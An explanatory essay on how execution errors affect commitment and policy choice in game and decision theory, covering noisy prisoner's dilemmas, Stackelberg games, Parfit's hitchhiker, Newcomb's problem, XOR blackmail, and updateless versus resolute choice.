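These figures assume that each player meets a copy of itself and that contrite players notice all their slips. Pavlov does badly against someone who always defects, because it cooperates every other round and averages only 0.5. Wu and Axelrod found that generous tit-for-tat was highly effective against players who hadn't adapted to noise, and that contrite tit-for-tat was even more effective when the other players had adapted.

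Two contrite players can recover from each execution error, so they still get more than 99 per cent of what players who made no errors would get.

### Errors by a player who commits first

Unlike the games so far, a *Stackelberg game* has a leader, who commits to a strategy first, and a follower, who chooses the best response to it. Security planners have used such games to schedule airport patrols and assign air marshals to flights, according to *Trembling-Hand Perfection in Extensive-Form Games with Commitment* (Farina, Marchesi and colleagues, 2018).

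*On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) uses this game to show the advantage of committing first. The row player is the leader, and her payoff is listed first.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Down | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

If neither player can commit, the row player chooses Up, which is better for her whatever the column player does. The column player therefore chooses Left, and both get 1. If she commits to Down, he chooses Right and she gets 2. Slips hardly matter here, because if she accidentally plays Up 1 per cent of the time, he still prefers Right and her average payoff rises to 2.01.

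She can do better by committing to toss a fair coin between Up and Down. Left and Right are then equally good for him, and if he chooses Right, she averages 2.5. But if she slips from Down to Up even slightly more often than from Up to Down, he prefers Left, and her average falls to about 0.5. She can prevent this by playing Down about 52 per cent of the time, including slips, which lowers her average only to 2.48.

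Farina and colleagues give an example where the leader can't protect herself from execution errors by changing her strategy. The follower can opt out, which gives both players 1, or let the leader choose. She then picks either an outcome that gives her 10 and him 1, or one that gives both nothing. She commits to the first outcome. If she is certain to carry this out, the follower gets 1 either way, so he loses nothing by letting her choose. But if she picks the wrong outcome with probability e, his expected payoff from letting her choose is only 1 − e, so he opts out and her payoff falls from 10 to 1, however small e is.

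The leader could solve this problem if she could also promise to share her winnings. If the error rate is 1 per cent and she offers him 0.02 out of her 10, he can expect 0.99 × 1.02, or about 1.01, from letting her choose. He lets her choose, and she averages about 9.88.

Economists often assume that an indifferent follower will do what the leader prefers, which gives a *strong* Stackelberg equilibrium. In the game without slips, that equilibrium gives the leader 10, but with slips she gets 1, however rare they are. So as slips become rarer, the limit of the strong equilibria may not be a strong equilibrium of the original game. Farina and colleagues prove that the limit is still a Stackelberg equilibrium in a broader sense, meaning that the leader's strategy is best for at least one way the follower might break ties. The outcome in which the leader gets 1 meets this definition because an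 indifferent follower might opt out.

The follower's errors also affect what the leader should commit to. In another of their examples, the leader lets the follower either end the game, which gives her 10 and him 1, or pass the move back to her. If he passes it back, he gets nothing, and she chooses between 1 and 0 for herself. He would only pass it back by mistake, so committing to take the 0 doesn't lower her payoff if he never errs. If he might err, she should commit to taking the 1.

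*Quasi-Perfect Stackelberg Equilibrium* (Marchesi, Farina and colleagues, 2018) adapts quasi-perfect equilibrium to these games, so each player allows for the other's later errors but not their own. In the game where the leader hopes for 10, ignoring her own errors doesn't help her, because the follower still takes them into account and opts out. She gets only 1 as long as he thinks she might slip, even if she never does.

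## Does choosing a whole policy in advance still work if it will be followed imperfectly?

The leader in a Stackelberg game does well only if the follower expects her to act on her commitment later. The philosopher Derek Parfit described a case where someone's life depends on such an expectation. You are dying of thirst in the desert, and a driver offers to take you to town if you pay him $1,000 when you arrive. You have no money with you, and he can't make you pay once you're there. If you care only about yourself and choose each act when its time comes, you will keep the money. The driver is good at reading faces and can tell you won't pay, so he leaves you behind. An agent that follows causal decision theory therefore dies in the desert, according to *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, an online introduction to the case.

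*Updateless choice* avoids this. The agent chooses the policy that looks best before it observes anything, then follows it whatever it observes. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* presents this as a remedy for dynamic inconsistency, in which an agent wants one thing now and a conflicting thing later. Paying in town is a better policy than keeping the money when judged from the desert, so an updateless agent pays, even though paying no longer benefits it.

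Wei Dai, who proposed the theory in 2009 in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, described the agent as a program that receives a string of all its memories and sensory data and chooses an output string. In this picture, an execution error happens after the program has produced its output, but the program can still allow for such errors. According to LessWrong, an updateless agent doesn't know its own acts in every possible world, but it knows something about them, just as you know that you are unlikely to walk into a wall. It uses its probabilities for its own acts when it chooses a policy. An agent that knows its error rate should therefore choose the policy with the highest executed value, taking into account how other people respond to its errors.

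Suppose you intend to pay the driver but have a chance e of forgetting. If he knows this, his credence that you will pay is 1 − e. If he requires a credence of at least q, he will rescue you only if

e ≤ 1 − q.

A driver who requires a 95 per cent chance of being paid will rescue you if you would forget to pay at most one time in 20, but one who requires certainty will leave behind anyone who might forget, however sincerely they intend to pay.

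Few drivers have reason to demand certainty that you will pay. If the trip costs the driver $950 and you offer $1,000, he breaks even when you are 95 per cent likely to pay. You can lower this threshold by offering more. If you forget 10 per cent of the time, an offer of $1,000 is worth only $900 to him, but an offer of $1,060 is worth $954, which covers his cost.

The driver may also misread you. Suppose half of all hitchhikers intend to pay and he judges 95 per cent of people correctly. If you look honest to him, he should be 95 per cent confident that you intend to pay. If honest hitchhikers forget 1 per cent of the time, he should be only about 94 per cent confident of getting the money, and he drives on. But you can have a reason to commit even if the driver is a poor judge of faces. If your life is worth $1,000,000 to you, committing to pay is worthwhile if it raises your chance of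 rescue by a tenth of a percentage point.

### Slips in Newcomb's problem

An agent in Newcomb's problem has committed to taking one box, but 1 per cent of the time it slips and takes both. The predictor might forecast the agent's choice by running a copy of it, which also slips 1 per cent of the time, independently of the original. Or the predictor might foresee exactly when the agent will slip. The agent's average payoffs are as follows.

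| | The copy slips independently | The predictor foresees the slip |
|---|---|---|
| When the agent takes one box | $990,000 | $1,000,000 |
| When the agent slips and takes both | $991,000 | $1,000 |
| Overall | $990,010 | $990,010 |

The overall figures are equal because the agent gets $1,000,000 if the opaque box is full, plus $1,000 if it takes both boxes. Its average payoff depends only on how often each of these happens, not on whether they happen together. With either predictor, the box is full 99 per cent of the time and the agent takes both 1 per cent of the time. This reasoning wouldn't apply to van Fraassen's prisoners, because their sentences can't be split into separate parts, one for each man's act, that add up to the total.

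If the agent compares its slips with its other rounds, though, the result depends on the predictor. It does $1,000 better when it slips with the copy, and $999,000 worse when it slips with the predictor that foresees slips. But an agent that means to take both boxes, and takes one by mistake 1 per cent of the time, averages $10,990 with either predictor. So taking one box is the better policy by the same amount in both cases, and the agent can't work out that amount from its slips.

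A predictor that reads the agent's policy and ignores slips would always fill the box, and the agent would average $1,000,010. An agent that never slipped would get $1,000,000, so slips earn the agent an extra $10 on average when the predictor ignores them, but cost it $9,990 on average when the predictor takes them into account.

Predicting a random error is much harder than reading a policy. In *One Doubt About Timeless Decision Theories*, Chris_Leong (2018) points out that someone who knows an agent's source code perfectly is still unlikely to know exactly what the agent is observing, because of random noise. He also doubts that a realistic predictor would be equally accurate about every agent, and imagines agents that want to eliminate other agents they can't predict. An agent might therefore want a low error rate partly to be easier to predict.

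### Boxes the agent can see into

In another version of Newcomb's problem, both boxes are transparent. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in the large box only if it predicts that the agent would take just that box on seeing it full. If the predictor is perfect and the agent never makes an execution error, an agent that would take only the full box always finds it full and gets $1,000,000, while an agent that would take both always finds the large box empty and gets $1,000.

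The second agent has made an expensive choice about what to do if it sees a full box. It never sees one, so it can't learn from experience what its policy costs. It also assigns probability zero to seeing one, so it can't calculate the evidential value of what it would do in that case.

*Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* shows how this causes trouble for an agent designed to handle predictors. An *infra-Bayesian* agent considers a set of possible worlds without assigning each a single probability, and judges every policy by the worst of them. Here, the set includes a world for each forecast the predictor might have made. If the agent's action contradicts a forecast, the model discards that world, because a perfect predictor can't be wrong.

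This works well when the large box is opaque. An agent that takes one box contradicts any forecast that it would take both. That leaves only a correct forecast and a full box, so the agent takes one box. With transparent boxes, the large box is left empty if the forecast is that the agent would take both boxes on seeing it full. The agent then never sees a full box, so it cannot contradict the forecast. In the worst case, it gets $1,000 whatever it would have done with a full box, so it has no reason to commit to taking only one.

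This problem fails a condition that the post calls *pseudocausality*. Roughly, a problem meets it if every bad policy differs from the best one in at least one situation that has a nonzero probability under the bad policy. Always taking both boxes is a bad policy, but it differs from the best one only when the box is full, and someone who follows it never sees a full box.

A little noise fixes this if the problem repeats. Suppose the predictor fills the box 1 per cent of the time even when it forecasts that the agent will take both. An agent that takes one box whenever it sees a full one can now occasionally contradict the forecast. The possibility that the predictor always expects it to take both keeps 99 per cent of its weight each round, which leaves 37 per cent of the original weight after 100 rounds and 0.7 per cent after 500. After enough rounds, committing to take one box is the best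 policy, though the agent still sees no advantage in it in a single round.

That noise comes from the predictor, but the agent's own slips can also make a full box possible. Suppose the predictor runs an independent copy of the agent that slips 1 per cent of the time. An agent that means to take both boxes will see a full box in one round in a hundred, because its copy took one by mistake. Its conditional probabilities are then well defined, but it still prefers to take both boxes, because that gets it $1,000 more whenever it sees a full box. To see the advantage of committing, it has to compare whole policies. Taking only the large box when it is full, and both when it is empty, earns about $990,020 on average, while always taking both earns about $10,990.

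Suppose the predictor foresees the agent's slips. The agent means to take only the large box if it is full, but today it would slip and take both. The predictor therefore leaves the large box empty. The agent takes both boxes, as its policy prescribes when the large box is empty, and leaves with $1,000. It has executed its policy exactly, since the slip never took place, but its tendency to slip has cost it $999,000. So even an agent that was sure of exact execution could lose money because of its error rate.

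Demski argues in *Coherent Care* that an updateless agent leaves the small box even when it sees that the large box is empty, because agents who would do that find the large box full. A reader objected that if the predictor considers only what the agent would do with a full box, the agent should obviously take both when the large one is empty. The reader seems right about that version of the problem, because leaving the $1,000 in the small box gains the agent nothing. If the agent sees an empty box one time in a hundred, it loses about $10 a round on average by leaving the money.

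Demski's answer is right for another version, in which the predictor leaves the large box empty only if it forecasts that the agent would take both boxes on seeing it empty. The best policy is then to take only the large box if it is empty and both boxes if it is full. An agent that never slipped would always get $1,001,000 and would never have to refuse the $1,000. If the forecast comes from an independent copy of the agent that slips 1 per cent of the time, the agent finds the large box empty in one round in a hundred, and in those rounds it nearly always gets nothing.

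### A letter that arrives before a slip

An agent's observations can also be evidence that it is about to make an execution error. In a problem called *XOR blackmail*, which the infra-Bayesian post also analyses, your house has a 1 per cent chance of a termite infestation that would cost you $1,000,000. A blackmailer knows whether you have termites and can predict what you will do. He sends you a letter saying that either you have no termites and will pay him $1,000, or you have termites and won't pay. He sends it only if this is true.

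The best policy is to refuse, since paying doesn't get rid of termites. If you never slip, you get a letter only when you have an infestation. But suppose you would pay by mistake 1 per cent of the time, and the blackmailer foresees this. The probabilities of getting a letter for each reason are

you have termites and will refuse: 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099

you have no termites and will pay by mistake: 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099.

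So if you get a letter, you should think it 50 per cent likely that you are about to pay by mistake, although you normally slip only 1 per cent of the time. Refusing is still the better policy. You lose about $10 on average in mistaken payments, compared with about $980 in payments if your policy is to pay. But if you relied on your usual error rate after opening the letter, you would be far too confident that you were going to refuse.

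### Is it still rational to pay?

Errors also make it harder to defend keeping a commitment. *Decision Theory with F@#!ed Up Reference Classes*, another forum post, considers a driver who always recognises hitchhikers who will pay, but also picks up 1 per cent of hitchhikers whatever they intend. If he made no exceptions, nobody who meant to cheat him would reach town, so committing to pay would not mean giving up a chance of a free ride, but because he does make them, some cheats reach town and keep their money.

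If a rescue is worth $1,000,000, the policy of paying is worth $999,000 on average and the policy of cheating is worth $10,000. But among only the people who reach town, those who pay get $999,000 and those who cheat get $1,000,000. The post raises the question of whether you should care about everyone or only the people who reach town. In case a sense of fairness to the driver influences the answer, the post also includes a driver who rescues your whole family and then demands the lives of half of them. Oddly, you would be content with either decision just after making it. If you cheat, you know that the driver picked you up anyway, while if you pay, you think there was only a 1 per cent chance that the driver would have picked you up if you were going to cheat.

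One reader answered that an agent that expected this problem and could rewrite its own program would make itself pay. That seems right, and it is a good reason to count all the hitchhikers when choosing a policy. But it doesn't show that someone who is already in town and never rewrote herself is irrational to keep the money.

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz makes this objection to a related theory by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, which also recommends taking one transparent box. Schwarz says the rational choice is to take both, because you are then guaranteed $1,000 more. Most people who take one box end up richer, but he denies that this makes their choice rational. He accepts that you should commit to taking one box if you can do so before the prediction. By this he means *binding* yourself, which turns your future self into an automaton that executes the plan.

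Binding yourself to a policy can stop you from reconsidering it, but it doesn't guarantee exact execution, because even an automaton can malfunction. Slips also illustrate Schwarz's point. If a committed agent sees a full box and takes both boxes by accident, it gets $1,000 more than if it had taken only the full one, as it intended. An updateless agent can agree that this slip was lucky without agreeing that it should have intended to take both, because agents who intend to take both rarely see a full box.

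Demski defends the updateless view by appealing to what unites an agent's decisions. He thinks many separate decisions are the work of a single agent mainly because they share a purpose, as the parts of an animal do, and that good advice shouldn't make them work against each other. The hitchhiker in the desert wants her later self to pay, so advice to keep the money helps one part of her life but harms the rest. Schwarz could reply that people's purposes change, and that someone who has reached town no longer needs a lift.

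### What to do after a slip

Suppose the driver takes you to town and you fully intend to pay him, but you absent-mindedly walk off. The next morning you find the $1,000 in your pocket. You could return to your policy, reconsider what is best now, or trust yourself less in future.

Because a policy also covers situations that you can reach only by slipping, yours should already cover the morning after. Suppose you forget to pay 10 per cent of the time, and notice in 80 per cent of those cases. If your policy is to pay as soon as you notice, the driver gets his money with probability

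0.9 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.98.

If your policy is to keep the money whenever you have forgotten, the driver gets it with probability 0.9. A driver who requires a probability of 0.95 would rescue you only if you had the first policy. He would have left you in the desert if you were the kind of person who reconsiders after a slip, because you would then see no benefit in paying.

When nobody responds to the agent's policy, it usually makes no difference whether the agent returns to the policy after a slip or chooses again. If the agent allowed for slips when it chose the policy, it already worked out the best action after each one, given what it would then know. For example, a robot that has put a block in the wrong place should pick it up either way.

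An agent that was certain it would never slip is in a worse position. It gave no weight to what would happen after a slip, so its policy may prescribe something useless there, like the game-playing strategy that was as likely to lose 2 as to get 1 after its first mistake. The slip also shows that the agent was wrong to think it would never slip, and it shouldn't keep acting on that belief just because it once chose a policy based on it. It should estimate its error rate realistically and choose again. But it should still choose a whole policy, the one it would have committed to if it had known that it could slip.

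An agent can trust itself less after an error and still follow its policy, because the policy can depend on its record. Suppose nine hitchhikers in ten forget to pay 1 per cent of the time, and the tenth forgets 20 per cent of the time. If you don't know which kind you are, your chance of forgetting is 2.9 per cent. After you forget once, the probability that you are the forgetful kind rises from 10 to about 69 per cent, and your chance of forgetting next time is about 14 per cent. A second driver who requires a 95 per cent chance of payment and knows your history should refuse your promise. You could have planned for this by adopting a policy of leaving your watch as security with any driver you meet after a missed payment.

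Demski's idea of *calibration* supports treating a slip as evidence. He thinks it is unfair to judge a way of making decisions by how it performs on false information, so an agent's beliefs should match what happens, including its own actions. An agent that slips 1 per cent of the time but is certain it never will is not calibrated. David Lewis thought decision theory should also advise agents who are not perfectly rational, especially in what they know about themselves. Demski accepts that agents may lack direct insight into how they decide, but thinks they should learn about their own behaviour over time.

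The philosopher Edward McClennen gave a different reason for returning to a plan in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). He defended what he called *resolute choice*, in which an agent adopts a plan and later acts on it, even where it would choose differently if it considered only what was still to come. McClennen argued that such an agent does better by its own standards than one that keeps reconsidering. Unlike Schwarz's automaton, a resolute agent still decides what to do when the time comes, and it counts having adopted the plan as a reason to act on it.

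A resolute hitchhiker pays because she resolved to, while an updateless one pays because paying is part of the best policy, even if she never considered it beforehand. The difference matters after an unexpected slip. If the resolute hitchhiker resolved only to pay on arrival and then fails to, she has no resolution about what to do the next morning. She can say that her plan was meant to get the driver his money, but she then has to interpret the plan as well as stick to it. An updateless agent instead works out what the best policy would have prescribed. *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* describes the updateless approach as one general commitment to do whatever it would have been good to commit to.

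That commitment covers every slip, but it is hard for an agent that makes mistakes to follow. The agent has to work out what would have looked best from an earlier point of view, and it can get this wrong. Demski also counts it as a drawback that updateless choice needs a *prior*, the beliefs the agent starts from, and it isn't clear what a real agent's prior should include. A hitchhiker who wants to keep the money could easily persuade herself that her earlier beliefs would have allowed it. A simple resolution to pay as soon as she notices would make that harder.

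An agent choosing a policy in advance also has to consider whether its later self will keep it. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, study when agents maintain their properties over time. Earlier researchers required an agent to prove that its later actions would meet some standard, but Löb's theorem was an obstacle. Stuart Armstrong noted that it isn't one for agents who reason with probabilities, and Demski and colleagues sketch basic results for such agents under several versions of updateless decision theory. An agent that sometimes slips can't soundly prove that all its later acts will match its policy, but it doesn't need such a proof to keep the policy. The hitchhiker who forgets to pay 2 per cent of the time still does far better in the desert than one who plans not to pay.
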